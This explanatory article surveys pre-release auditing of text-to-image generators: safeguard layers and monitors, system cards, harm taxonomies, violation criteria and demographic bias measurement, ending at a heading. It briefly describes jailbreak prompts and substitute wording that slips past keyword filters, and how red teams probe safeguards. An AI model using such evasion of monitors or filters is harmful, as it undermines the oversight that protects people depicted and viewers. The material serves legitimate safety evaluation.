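# Auditing text-to-image models before release for robustness and harmful outputs

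## What does it mean to audit an image generator before release?

A text-to-image model is a machine-learning system that turns a written request, called a prompt, into a picture. Some prompts also include a picture for the model to alter. Services such as OpenAI's ChatGPT offer these models to the public, and a model that makes party invitations can also make sexual images of real people or fake news photographs. In an audit before release, auditors examine whether the model and its safeguards let such pictures through, while the developer can still change the product or hold it back.

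### How a prompt becomes an image

An image generator first uses a language model, called the text encoder, to convert the prompt into a list of numbers called an embedding. Prompts with similar meanings have similar embeddings, so many wordings can produce much the same picture, and a filter that looks for particular words is weak protection. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that testers of an early version found that innocent words could stand in for the ones the filters were meant to catch.

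Most image generators then use diffusion. In training, the developer takes a captioned picture x, mixes in random noise ε to get a noisy picture a·x + b·ε, and trains a neural network to estimate ε from the noisy picture and the caption. The proportions a and b range from nearly all picture to nearly all noise, so the network learns to handle every noise level. To make a new image, the software starts from pure noise and removes a little of it at each step, using the prompt's embedding to guide the result. Latent diffusion models, such as early versions of Stable Diffusion, do this on a compressed version of the image, which a decoder expands into pixels at the end.

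Multimodal models, which handle both text and pictures, can instead use an autoregressive method. The model produces an image as a sequence of tokens, small units from a fixed vocabulary. It picks each token from a probability distribution that depends on the prompt and the earlier tokens, and a decoder then turns the sequence into a picture. OpenAI (2025) adopted this method for the image generator inside its GPT-4o model, in contrast to DALL·E, a separate diffusion model, and warned that the change brought new abilities and new risks. One of the new abilities is to transform a picture the user provides.

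A random seed, the number that starts the computer's random-number generator, determines the initial noise in a diffusion model and the choices among likely tokens in an autoregressive model, so the same prompt gives a different picture with a new seed. If one seed in twenty yields a harmful picture for some prompt, a tester who tries the prompt once has a 95% chance of seeing nothing wrong. A single acceptable picture is therefore weak evidence that a prompt is safe.

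### One request through a hosted service

Users of a hosted service interact with the model and its developer's safeguards, meaning everything that keeps harmful images from the user. Safeguards begin with the training data. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how the company removed violent and sexual pictures from the hundreds of millions of captioned images it had collected for DALL·E 2. *A Systematic Review of Open Datasets Used in Text-to-Image (T2I) Gen AI* (Bavalatti, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes safeguards added later: extra training of the finished model, and classifiers (programs that sort material into acceptable and unacceptable) that check the prompt, the image or the two together.

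Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a politician and asks ChatGPT to place him at the scene of a crime. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, describes how the system handles such a request. A language model first checks the request against OpenAI's policies and refuses it if it violates them. If the request passes, a second model, the monitor, examines the text and the photograph together, since a harmless photograph and a harmless sentence can combine into a malicious edit. The image generator runs only after this check. The monitor then examines the finished picture and can withhold it before the user sees anything.

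A harmful request can also produce a harmless picture. In the previous version's "thinking" mode, the system reasons and can search the web before it makes the image. OpenAI trained this mode to turn harmful requests into safe ones, according to its *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026). A tester who sees an acceptable picture therefore does not know whether the model failed to understand the request, avoided the harmful content as trained, or produced a harmless image by chance because of the random seed.

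An audit can test the generator alone or the whole system, including the filters that limit what users receive. OpenAI did both on the same images for Images 2.0. It generated images from prompts it had written to provoke violations, used an automated judge to decide which images broke its policies, and then determined whether the prompt check or the image check would have stopped each violating image. In the standard mode, 685 of 3,112 images broke the policies, and 27 of those would have passed both checks. Both counts are needed to see how much the product depends on its filters without greatly overestimating what users see.

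The bare-model figure matters most where the filters may be absent, as with open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards. It also helps the developer decide whether to fix the model's training or the checks around it. The whole-system figure is a better guide to a hosted product, but it holds only for the configuration tested. In 2023, outside experts tested DALL·E 3 both in ChatGPT and through the API, which other companies' software uses to send requests. OpenAI noted that the two had different safeguards and could give different results. Adjustable settings add to the number of possible configurations. Images 2.6, released in November 2026, lets developers choose how much the model plans a scene before generating it, separately from the level of detail, according to Mediasat's *OpenAI’s new Images 2.6 model can create animated GIFs* (2026).

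### The parts of an audit

An audit has an object, criteria, a method, evidence and a verdict. The object is the release candidate, which is the exact combination of model, safeguards and settings that the developer proposes to release. Images 2.5 had two release candidates because OpenAI offered a precise model and a fast one, and it tested each model together with its safeguards.

An audit's criteria define what counts as a failure and how much failure is too much. The audit needs a violation criterion, which is a written rule specific enough to apply to a single image. A general ban on "violent content" is of little use because two people can apply it to the same picture and disagree.

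The method covers which prompts to use, how many images to generate per prompt and how to judge the images. Testers can write their own prompts or borrow them. Bavalatti and colleagues examined eight public collections, which ranged from 200 prompts to almost 56,000 and totaled 119,561. They point out that people use such collections both to train filters and to test them. An auditor has to find out whether the developer trained the filter on the test prompts, because a good score would then be poor evidence of how the filter handles other prompts.

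The auditor keeps the prompts, the images, the judgements and a record of what each safeguard did as evidence, so that someone else can check the results. The auditor then applies the criteria to this evidence to reach a verdict, which is to release the model, repair it and test it again, or withhold it.

Published cards are weakest on how developers decide whether test results are good enough for release. In its main safety test of Images 2.5, OpenAI compared the new models with Images 2.0 and concluded that they generally did as well or better. It named no failure rate that would have stopped the release. Such a comparison can detect a version that has become worse, but if the earlier version was not good enough, a new one can match it and still pass. OpenAI did use fixed thresholds elsewhere in the card, for dangerous knowledge of biology and of computer attacks.

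Testing for dangerous skills lies on the border between an audit and a capability benchmark. Benchmarks for image generators usually measure average quality, such as how closely pictures match their prompts or how much a batch of them resembles real photographs. A model can have an excellent average and still produce a few appalling pictures. For biology and computer attacks, however, the skill itself is the danger. OpenAI took test questions meant for language models, told the image model to render its reasoning and answer inside a picture, and graded only the answer, with a high score counting against release.

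An audit can include red-teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to make a system fail. OpenAI's *Response to NIST Executive Order on AI*, a submission to the US standards agency, distinguishes red-teaming by a company's own staff, by outsiders who work with the company, and by AI models that write attacks and sort the results. A red team that gets a forbidden picture has proved that the failure exists but not how often it occurs, and a red team that finds nothing may have looked in the wrong places. OpenAI's 2023 DALL·E 3 system card says that red-teaming was "not intended to be a comprehensive assessment". *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) adds that findings become outdated because developers keep changing a product after testing, and recommends turning the findings into evaluations that the company can run again.

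Monitoring after release covers what real users ask for, including requests no tester thought of, but by the time it finds a failure, someone may already have the image. A limited trial can supply some of this information earlier. OpenAI gave an early version of DALL·E 3 to a small group and analysed more than 100,000 of their requests. It found that the model sometimes produced images of public figures users hadn't named. Before launch, it added refusals, more blocked names and a classifier that removed such images after generation.

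### Who does the auditing, and with what access

Internal auditors work for the developer. Commissioned auditors are outsiders whom the developer invites or pays, usually with an agreement on what they may examine and publish. Independent auditors choose their own questions and need nobody's permission to publish their findings. The automated tests in OpenAI's cards are internal. Outsiders can evaluate systems already in public use without a developer's invitation. For example, *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) applied one protocol to seven models, including the image generators Nano Banana Pro and Seedream 4.5, using standard test prompts, adversarial prompts (chosen because they make a system fail) and tests in several languages.

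What any of these people can find out depends on their access. An auditor who sees only outputs, either a picture or a refusal for each prompt, can estimate what reaches users. But when no picture arrives, the auditor often cannot tell whether the generator produced something harmful that the last check caught. With logs of which safeguard acted, the auditor can tell, and can also produce the kind of count that OpenAI published for Images 2.0 and identify a product that relies on a single layer. With the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, an auditor can run the generator without its filters, fix the seed to reproduce a failure exactly, and generate as many images as the budget allows. Weights alone don't let an auditor test the hosted system, because the company's filters run separately.

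Auditors who are more independent of the developer tend to have less access to the model. The developer's own staff can have the logs and weights, but they work for a company that wants to release the model. Outsiders who have no agreement with the developer can audit as they choose, but they can usually examine only the outputs. Before release, they cannot examine even the outputs of a hosted model unless the developer gives them access.

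### From the DALL·E 2 card to the cards of 2026

A system card is a developer's published account of a system's risks, tests and safeguards. OpenAI wrote one for DALL·E 2 in 2022. Its opening lines, preserved by the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms from AI, describe it as a summary of "initial findings" on the risks and on the measures against them during a preview. Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022) reported that OpenAI had asked 23 outside researchers to attack the system that February, and that one of their main suggestions was to let in only trusted users at first. OpenAI did so, admitting about 400 people. Miles Brundage, then its head of policy research, told Vox that a small release teaches developers things they could not predict. The reporter was not persuaded that this justified a launch, since many of the problems were already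 well known.

The safeguards of that time are no longer current, but their general structure has lasted. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2* page describes filters on prompts and uploaded images, and monitoring by both software and people. For DALL·E 3, in October 2023, OpenAI added a step in which ChatGPT rewrote the user's prompt and removed the names of public figures. The DALL·E 3 system card combined red-teamers' examples with some measurements, many of which covered a single classifier or a single kind of picture. OpenAI's 2025 *GPT-4o image generation system card addendum* concentrated on the risks that the new generator added to those of earlier products.

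The two cards from April and September 2026 are closer to audit reports. OpenAI ran a large set of hostile prompts through the whole system and published counts of what got through. For Images 2.5, it also broke the counts down by kind of harm and warned that the automated labels may contain errors and that the results apply only to one fixed set of prompts and the configurations it tested. In both cards, OpenAI tested its own product with its own prompts, so its rates cannot safely be compared with another company's. The cards also go out of date quickly. Images 2.6 appeared less than two months after Images 2.5, and OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page already lists a separate card for it.

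The number of pictures has changed even more than the documents. In May 2022, about a month into the preview, OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022) reported over 3 million images in total. By September 2026, people were making more than 3 billion a week with the company's image models, or about 3 million every ten minutes, based on the weekly figure in OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026). Mediasat gives the company's November figure as 4 billion.

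If one image in a million were a serious failure, a generator making 3 billion images a week would produce 3,000 of them. A test of a few thousand everyday prompts would almost certainly find none, so it makes sense to test with prompts written to provoke failures, which can reveal rare problems in a test of manageable size. But multiplying the resulting failure rate by 3 billion would not show how many harmful images users receive, and OpenAI warns that its figures do not represent ordinary traffic.

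## Which harmful outputs should an audit look for?

Before writing prompts to provoke failures, auditors must decide which failures to look for. Developers usually sort harmful images by what they show, such as violence or nudity. Sorting them by who gets hurt also helps, because a list written with one victim in mind tends to leave out the others. For example, the benchmark *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025) draws its 14 kinds of risky image from the usage policies of four image generators and three technology companies. They fall into three groups: content that offends users, content that exposes companies to copyright claims, and political content that causes controversy. A fake nude of a real woman would count there as pornography that offends the user, although it harms the woman most.

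### Who gets hurt

Gore, sexual content and pictures of self-harm can hurt the viewer, especially one who did not ask for them. *Holistic Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models* (Lee, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2023) tested 26 models on real users' prompts that were not toxic in wording but were likely to produce inappropriate pictures. Several models, including Stable Diffusion, produced such pictures more than 10% of the time, while three others did so less than 1% of the time. Those models are now old, but the result is still a good reason to test innocent wording along with hostile wording. Some pictures in this group are not shocking, such as those that make starvation look glamorous. *Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) includes eating disorders under self-harm.

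An intimate or compromising image can harm the person depicted even if they have never used the service. A text prompt can name a celebrity but can rarely produce a private person's face, so someone who wants to humiliate a former partner will upload a photograph. An audit that uses only text prompts will miss most of these victims. The problem gets worse as models improve, partly because their images look more real. OpenAI listed photorealism among the new risks of its GPT-4o image generator in 2025, and it warned in its cards for Images 2.0 and Images 2.5 that greater realism could allow more convincing deepfakes (realistic fake pictures of real people or events). An audit should also cover sexual images of children, but this requires separate methods because creating such images is a crime.

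Hateful images attack a group, for instance by drawing its members as vermin, but pictures can also harm a group when no one meant them as an attack. *Back to the Communities* (2025) uses a list of five types of harm from earlier work by Shelby and colleagues. Representational harms include stereotypes, demeaning portrayals and leaving a group out. Allocative harms deprive a group of money or opportunities, and quality-of-service harms arise when a system works worse for some people than for others. Interpersonal harms affect relationships between people, and social harms affect society as a whole. Demographic bias needs its own tests because an auditor can't tell from one picture that a model leaves a group out, though one picture is enough to recognize a demeaning portrayal.

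False news pictures and forged documents harm the public or whoever relies on them, such as a bank that accepts a forged identity card. These images work only if people believe them, so the risk grows as models improve at realism and at small, legible text. OpenAI advertised dense text as a strength of Images 2.0. *Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models* has categories for deception and for public health, where a false picture about a treatment could lead patients to harm themselves.

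Finally, a picture can endanger people who never see it. A diagram of how to make a poison may not shock or insult anyone, but it can lead to harm later if someone follows the instructions.

### Privacy and copied training images

A generated image can violate privacy by showing a real person in an invented scene or by reproducing a training image. Gu (2024) explains in *A Survey on Responsible Generative AI* that a model's weights contain information about individual training examples, and that researchers have used text-to-image models to recreate some of their training images. A copy of a medical photograph exposes the patient, and a copy of an illustration may infringe the artist's copyright.

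A judge cannot detect copying from the output alone, because a copied photograph of a stranger looks like any other photograph of a stranger. The auditor has to compare outputs with the training images, which usually only the developer has. Gu also reviews membership inference, a family of methods for working out whether a particular picture was in the training data.

Lee and colleagues used an easier test for copying. They ran a detector for watermarks, the marks that photo agencies print across their pictures, reasoning that a model that draws watermarks may be infringing copyright or trademarks. CogView2 drew them most often, while GigaGAN, whose developers had removed watermarked pictures from its training data, almost never did. But the test is limited, since removing watermarked pictures from the data doesn't stop a model from copying unmarked ones. Lee and colleagues also asked members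 of the public to rate originality, and cautioned that artists and lawyers might judge differently.

*UniSAFE* (2026) puts intellectual property and personal likeness in one category, "Legal Rights". An auditor needs different evidence for each, because a viewer can recognize a famous face but not a copy of an unfamiliar training photograph. For Images 2.5, OpenAI said that it filters personal information out of its training data, but it published no test of whether the models reproduce training images.

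### Three taxonomies and what they leave out

A taxonomy of harms lists the categories an audit is meant to cover. The table compares the categories in OpenAI's September 2026 card with those in two academic benchmarks, T2ISafety (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) and Holistic Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models, or HEIM (Lee and colleagues, 2023).

| Who or what is at risk | OpenAI, Images 2.5 | Li and colleagues, T2ISafety | Lee and colleagues, HEIM |
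|---|---|---|---|
| Viewer | Sexual; violence and gore; self-harm | Sexual; violence, including self-harm; disturbing | Prompts on sex, violence, self-harm and shocking images |
| Person depicted | Part of "Other" | Public figures; humiliation | Prompts on harassment |
| Groups | Hate; extremism | Hate; fairness by gender, age and race | Prompts on hate; bias |
| Public | Political | Identity documents; counterfeiting | No category |
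| Third parties | Wrongdoing; separate tests on biology and computer attacks | Illegal activity | Prompts on illegal activity |
| Owners of images | No category | Copyright and trademark infringement | Watermarks; rated originality |

OpenAI's results vary widely across its nine categories (the table omits one, "Abuse"). For the more precise of the two Images 2.5 models, 88% of the hostile prompts about hate led to a safe picture. Only 10% of the sexual prompts did, and the safeguards blocked nearly all the rest. Protection against sexual images therefore depends heavily on the filters, which the overall average does not show. Wrongdoing had the largest share of unsafe pictures that would have reached the user, at 2.9%, compared with 1.1% overall.

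Pictures of real people are harder to track in these results. The "Other" category combines fabricated or compromising depictions of real people with religious figures, religious satire and jailbreak attempts, which are prompts written to get around the safeguards. A jailbreak is a method of attack that could lead to any kind of harm. Because the card gives one figure for the whole category, compromising pictures could become more common while the total fell. The card also gives no separate results for forged documents, copyright or demographic bias.

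Li and colleagues built the T2ISafety benchmark from regulations and companies' policies, and divided its three domains (fairness, toxicity and privacy) into 12 tasks and 44 categories. Testing the domains separately was useful because the same model could score quite differently on each. SDXL, an open-weight model, had the best toxicity result, with safe images for 83% of the prompts, but scored only 67% on privacy. Stable Diffusion 3, a later model in the same family, scored 60% on toxicity and 34% on privacy.

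T2ISafety's privacy domain includes politicians, celebrities, entrepreneurs and intellectuals, but has no category for private people. Its categories of illegal activity, such as robbery and explosions, describe what a picture shows, so an illustrated recipe for a poison does not clearly fit any of them. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they have not covered misinformation and deepfakes well. They also had annotators give each unsafe picture only its main category, so a picture that is both sexual and humiliating is counted in only one of those categories.

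HEIM, by Lee and colleagues, comes from a time when harm was a small part of evaluation. Toxicity was one of the 12 aspects of image generators it tested, alongside others such as beauty and speed. The toxicity prompts covered seven kinds of harm, but two of the four automated measures checked for nudity or "not safe for work" material, and the other two counted how often Stable Diffusion or DALL·E 2 blocked its own output. A hateful cartoon without nudity could easily have passed. HEIM had no category for deception or dangerous instructions, and it even gave models credit for depicting historical figures well, as a test of knowledge.

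The omission of deception is easier to understand given HEIM's realism scores. Human raters gave real photographs an average of 4.48 out of 5, and no model scored above 3, so few people would have mistaken the generated images for news photographs. A list of harms can become outdated as models improve, so auditors should review it for each release.

An audit can also list a category of harm but include few prompts that test for it. Bavalatti and colleagues examined eight public prompt collections and found that a single collection on sexual content supplied 47% of the prompts. The collections also defined their labels inconsistently, using "NSFW" and "sexual content" for much the same thing. Bavalatti and colleagues discarded the original labels and reclassified every prompt under one taxonomy. An auditor who combines existing collections should do the same, then count the prompts for each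 harm.

### Dangerous instructions in a picture

Before releasing Images 2.0 in April 2026, OpenAI tested whether the model could draw useful instructions for making biological weapons. OpenAI wrote prompts for pictures, such as infographics, that could help a novice make dangerous substances like biotoxins (poisons from living things). A bioweapons expert checked the pictures and found a few accurate enough that they might help a novice.

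OpenAI responded by treating the model as if it had "high capability" in biology, a level in the company's Preparedness Framework for tracking abilities that could lead to severe harm. It adapted its biological safety policy for images and had its monitor apply the policy to all of the generator's inputs and outputs. Human reviewers and other AI models also look for repeated misuse, and OpenAI suspends some of the accounts involved.

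OpenAI tested the monitor on 772 images in this risk category. It reported, without giving figures, that the monitor's recall (the share of dangerous images it catches) and precision (the share of flagged images that are dangerous) were comparable to those of its text safeguards. Precision also depends on how often the monitor flags harmless images, such as a textbook diagram of a cell, and OpenAI did not say how many harmless images it used.

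For Images 2.5, OpenAI replaced an expert's review of pictures with the image model's results on test questions meant for language models. It also added tests for computer attacks, which it had left out for Images 2.0, saying that image models cannot write and run code in a way that would make such attacks easier to scale. Neither Images 2.5 model reached the threshold for high capability in biology or computer attacks, but OpenAI kept the biological safeguards.

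The newer tests are easier to repeat and to compare with a threshold. But they measure what the model knows, and a model that knows little biology might still turn information from the user's prompt into a clear diagram. Images 2.0 could also search the web in its thinking mode. The expert's review came closer to testing the actual danger, that a novice could get a usable picture. However, it relied on one person's judgement, and OpenAI did not publish how many pictures the expert saw or rejected. A low score on the newer tests does not refute the expert's finding, so keeping the safeguards was reasonable.

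### From a policy to a violation criterion

The auditor cannot count failures until each harm category has a criterion for deciding which images are violations. Suppose a developer's policy forbids graphic violence, and the auditor has three images to judge: a photorealistic picture of a wounded soldier in a ruined street, a labelled drawing of an abdominal operation, and a horror film poster with a blood-smeared zombie.

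An auditor who sorted images by subject could reject all three. *Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models* gives war scenes as an example of violence, and its public health category covers the treatment of disease, which would include the operation. T2ISafety has a category for horror. But historians, medical teachers and film-makers have good reasons to ask for such pictures. If the criterion counts them as failures, the developer may tighten the filters to improve the score and end up blocking acceptable requests, which is called over-refusal.

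It is better to start with the harm. A rule on graphic violence mainly protects viewers from the shock of seeing a body torn open. The auditor can then write down what must be visible, how realistic it must look and what the exceptions are. For example:

*An image is a failure if it shows an open wound, exposed internal tissue or a severed body part in realistic detail, unless labels in the image identify the anatomy or medical procedure shown.*

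Under this rule, the soldier's picture fails if the wound is visible and passes if a bandage covers it. Newspapers sometimes print photographs of terrible wounds because the photographs record real events. A generated picture does not, so an exception for news would be hard to justify. The bandaged version could still break a separate rule on false news if it seems to show a real battle, so the auditor should check each picture against every criterion.

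The drawing of the operation passes because it has labels. Without them it might fail, and a medical illustrator who planned to add labels later could reasonably object. The developer could respond by exempting line drawings too. The zombie passes because the rule does not mention blood on its own, but a poster with a realistic severed head would fail. A developer who wants to let adults make such posters should change the rule, since otherwise judges will each make their own exceptions. The auditor can attach these cases to the criterion, with the verdicts and reasons, as examples for later judges.

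The criterion must also specify whether the judge sees the prompt. For the operation, visible labels are better evidence than the user's stated purpose, because anyone can claim to be a teacher. But for a picture of a politician in handcuffs, the prompt may be the only sign of whether the user wanted satire or a fake news photograph. According to OpenAI, the monitor for Images 2.5 considers the intent of the prompt as well as the content policies.

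A rule written for single images may not cover everything a product can make. Mediasat reported that Images 2.6 can make animated GIFs from a series of frames, and frames that are harmless individually could show an assault when played in sequence. The criterion for such a product should apply to the whole animation.

OpenAI says it used to match images to a taxonomy of subjects and now puts more weight on the risk of real harm. This should make its results more meaningful. However, it did not publish the rules its automated judge applied in either 2026 card, so an outsider cannot tell how it would have counted the wounded soldier.

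### Which harms come first

Auditors don't have time to test every harm equally well, so they commonly set priorities by multiplying likelihood by severity. Suppose one image in 10,000 is mildly upsetting, with a severity of 1, and one in 10 million seriously damages somebody's life, with a severity of 10,000. The expected harm per image is 0.0001 for the first and 0.001 for the second, so the rarer failure matters ten times as much. The severity scores are matters of judgement, though, and giving the serious harm a score of 500 would reverse the order.

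Estimates of likelihood should come from real use where possible, rather than from prompts written to provoke failures. OpenAI says it has studied how harms appear in its products. A new feature has no record of use, so the auditor has to consider what it makes easier. For instance, Mediasat reported that Images 2.6 lets other companies' software mark the exact part of a picture to change. This helps with correcting product photographs, but it could also make it easier to alter photographs of people.

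Reversibility is whether anyone can undo the damage. A viewer can close a gory picture, but a false news picture is harder to correct. The developer can help by making the picture's origin detectable. OpenAI attaches a record of origin to its images in the industry format C2PA and adds SynthID, an invisible watermark from Google DeepMind. If people check for these marks in time, they can expose a fake before it does much damage. The marks help a woman in a fake nude far less, because proof that the picture is false does not make her colleagues forget it, and copies may circulate for years. This is a reason to give intimate images a higher priority than their frequency alone would suggest.

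Multiplying a harm's probability by its severity is unreliable when the harm is catastrophic and irreversible, because a small error in a tiny probability greatly changes the result. A developer can decide to apply strict safeguards against such harms regardless of the estimate, as OpenAI did with biology.

Auditors should then use more prompts for higher-priority harms. In OpenAI's results for Images 2.5, the percentages for extremism could have come from as few as 39 prompts. Neither new model produced an unsafe picture that would have reached the user, but 39 prompts are too few to rule out rare failures.

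### Where people disagree about harm

A criterion for hate symbols has to specify the setting as well as the symbol, because a rule that seems obvious in one country can be wrong in another. *Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models* lists the swastika as a hate symbol, which it is on a Nazi flag. But it is also an ancient sacred sign for Hindus, Buddhists and Jains, so a criterion that rejected every swastika would reject accurate pictures of many Indian temples.

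People can also miss harms to groups they don't belong to. *Going PLACES* (2026) describes a red-teaming exercise in which communities in the Global South (broadly, the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America) looked for harms specific to their regions and cultures. Participants entered prompts that seemed safe. When the model produced a harmful picture, they explained the harm and wrote a new prompt describing what the model had drawn. The difference between the two prompts showed what had gone wrong. Many of the failures were representational harms.

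Prompts like these are called implicitly adversarial because they read as harmless but produce a harmful image. A developer who tests only openly hostile requests will miss them. The exercise shows that local knowledge can reveal harms missing from an auditor's list. *Harm is not Universal* (2026) calls for toxic content detection that is specific to each community.

It is less clear what to do when the affected group and the wider public disagree. Li and colleagues settled disagreements between annotators by majority vote, which is practical but can hide an insult if the people it targets are in the minority. Giving every group a veto could block pictures that other people think should be allowed. For example, OpenAI counts religious satire among the things its safeguards should guard against. Some believers will welcome that, but others, along with many non-believers, want to protect the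 freedom to mock religion. More testing will not settle the question, so the developer has to choose a rule and write it down. The auditor can then report how many pictures broke the rule, and how many the rule allowed but members of the affected group judged harmful.

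## How is bias in pictures of people measured?

Some bias in pictures of people appears only in a distribution, which is the share of images that show each kind of person, so auditors have to examine many images together. If a generator draws a man for 85 of every 100 requests for "a doctor", the textbooks and advertisements that people make with it will contain few women doctors. No violation criterion for single images will catch this, because one picture of a male doctor is not objectionable on its own.

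*GLEaN* (2026) makes such patterns visible by blending more than a thousand images from one prompt into a single portrait. *Stable Bias* (Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues, 2023) presented a similar tool that aligns and averages the faces generated for each profession. A blurrier average means that the faces varied more.

### From prompts to a distribution

To measure bias, an auditor writes neutral prompts, which do not mention the attribute being tested. These prompts often name occupations because governments publish statistics on who does each job. The auditor generates many images per prompt and labels each person's apparent gender, ethnicity or age. The auditor then compares each group's share of the images with a reference distribution, the shares that the auditor would accept as unbiased.

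Studies vary widely in how many images they generate. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025) used 10 per prompt, *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025) used 50, and *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestri, 2026) used 400. If a generator drew men and women equally often, a set of 10 images would still differ from an even split by 12 percentage points on average through chance alone, compared with about 6 points for a set of 50 and 2 for a set of 400. Ten images are therefore enough to detect an extreme bias, such as every CEO being a man, but not to distinguish a mild bias from chance.

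### A hundred doctors

A simple way to compare two distributions is the total variation distance. If pᵢ is the share of images in category i and qᵢ is the share in the reference, then

TV = ½ × Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

The result is the share of images that would have to change category to match the reference. It ranges from 0, when the two distributions are identical, to 1, when they share no categories.

Suppose an auditor generates 100 images of "a doctor" and 85 look like men. Against an equal split, the distance is ½ × (|0.85 − 0.50| + |0.15 − 0.50|) = 0.35. Mind the Product's *How ChatGPT learned to mask its image bias without fixing it* quotes a 2023 Bloomberg analysis in which women made up 39% of US doctors but only 7% of the doctors drawn by Stable Diffusion. Against the 39% workforce share, the distance for the auditor's images is 0.24. A developer with a limit of 0.30 would therefore fail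 the generator if the reference is an equal split, but pass it if the reference is the workforce share.

The reference can also change which of two versions looks better. Say the developer produces two repaired versions, A and B:

| Generator | Images read as men | Distance from equal split | Distance from US doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Version A | 61 | 0.11 | 0 |
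| Version B | 50 | 0 | 0.11 |

Both repairs are improvements, but the auditor cannot rank them without deciding what the pictures should match. The auditor should also report the shares themselves, because the distance does not show which way the pictures are skewed. A generator that drew 72 men would be as far from the US workforce as version B, but in the opposite direction.

Some auditors replace the distance with a significance test, which checks whether chance could explain the gap. *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* used one to compare 30 professions with an equal gender split. A low p-value is a poor guide to the size of the bias. A generator that matched the real workforce would also often fail this test, since women hold 87% of the jobs on average in the most female fifth of the professions that Luccioni and colleagues studied.

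### The studies of 2023

For *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (2023), Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues used Stable Diffusion to generate 100 images for each of ten occupations. They labelled the faces with CLIP, the model Stable Diffusion used to represent text and images as embeddings. They averaged CLIP's embeddings of real photographs for each gender and race, using the identities the subjects had stated themselves. They then assigned each generated face the gender and race whose averages were closest to its embedding.

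By this measure, 99% of the software developers were white, compared with 56% in the US workforce. All the flight attendants were women, although women were only a slight majority in the labour statistics. In those statistics, a larger share of cooks than of chefs were white, but the model drew most cooks as non-white and most chefs as white. Chefs earn nearly twice as much as cooks, so here race in the pictures followed the prestige of the job rather than the labour statistics.

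Luccioni and colleagues compared three text-to-image models on 146 professions. They ran the images through captioning software and counted the gendered words. Among captions that mentioned a gender, women appeared in 38% for Stable Diffusion 1.4, 33% for Stable Diffusion 2 and 20% for DALL·E 2, compared with an average of 47% in the US workforce. A second analysis sorted the professions into fifths by their share of women, which showed where the models went wrong in a way that a single average would have hidden. Stable Diffusion 1.4 came close to the real shares in the most male and most female fifths. In the middle fifth, where women hold 47% of the jobs, only 32% of its images and 6% of DALL·E 2's resembled those the same model made for prompts about women.

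Safeguards can increase bias. According to Luccioni and colleagues, the developers of DALL·E 2 found that filtering explicit pictures out of the training data made bias worse, and they had to compensate for it later. A developer who changes a filter to reduce sexual images should therefore repeat the bias tests too.

### What newer models draw

Balestri tested the versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 that were public in January 2026. Four prompts asked for a photorealistic "human being", "person", "individual" or "someone", and face-analysis software labelled the 3,200 resulting images. Women appeared in 93.7% of Gemini's images, while men appeared in 70.6% of GPT's. Pooling the two sets gives 61.5% women, which hides the models' opposite skews. The software classed the people as white in about 96% of each model's images.

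GPT Image 1.5 drew men for 99% of requests for "a human being" but only 28% of requests for "someone". An auditor who tried only one of these phrases could have reported a strong bias in either direction, so an audit should use several wordings that people treat as interchangeable.

Open-weight models vary as much. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) compared faces from eight models with estimates for the world population. Four models generated too many men, two generated women more than 80% of the time, and only Kolors and Wan2.1 came reasonably close to balance. For race, the distance from the population estimates was 0.23 to 0.74 for seven of the models and larger for the eighth.

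*A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) measured distances from US census data, using prompts that indirectly indicate race through an occupation, a surname or a place. The average distance was 0.310 for Flux Schnell and 0.312 for Google's Imagen 4 Fast, a difference too small to matter much. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo was the furthest from the census on every kind of prompt. These distances can't be compared with those in *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* because the references and prompts differ.

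Developers have published less about measuring this bias than outsiders have. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) compares the GPT-4o generator with DALL·E 3 on prompts such as "a happy person" or "a doctor". For pictures of one person, the share of men fell from 86% with DALL·E 3 to 79% with GPT-4o, and the share of people classed as white fell from 90% to 67%. The share classed as Black rose from zero to 19%. Overall variety increased, but the share classed as East Asian fell from 7% to 2%.

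OpenAI put more weight on two other measures. One is Shannon entropy, which for two categories with shares p and 1 − p is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). It is 0 when every image falls in one category and 1 when the split is even, so it implicitly uses an equal split as its reference. The 85 male doctors would score 0.61. OpenAI reported 0.27 for gender in pictures of one person, up from 0.17 for DALL·E 3. A pool of images with 79% men would score 0.74, which suggests that OpenAI averaged the scores of separate prompts and that many of those prompts produced almost all men or almost all women.

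The other measure is the share of prompts whose 20 images showed more than one gender, which was 46% for the GPT-4o generator. The test is lenient, because a prompt that produced men 85% of the time would still pass in 96% of 20-image sets.

OpenAI published no comparable figures in its cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5. Balestri's test of GPT Image 1.5 used different prompts and labelling software from the test that produced the 67% of March 2025, so its apparently worse result may not mean that the model regressed. Balestri also sent prompts through Microsoft's Azure API, whose safeguards may differ from ChatGPT's. Finding out whether the model regressed would require running the same test on both versions.

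### Worse pictures of some people

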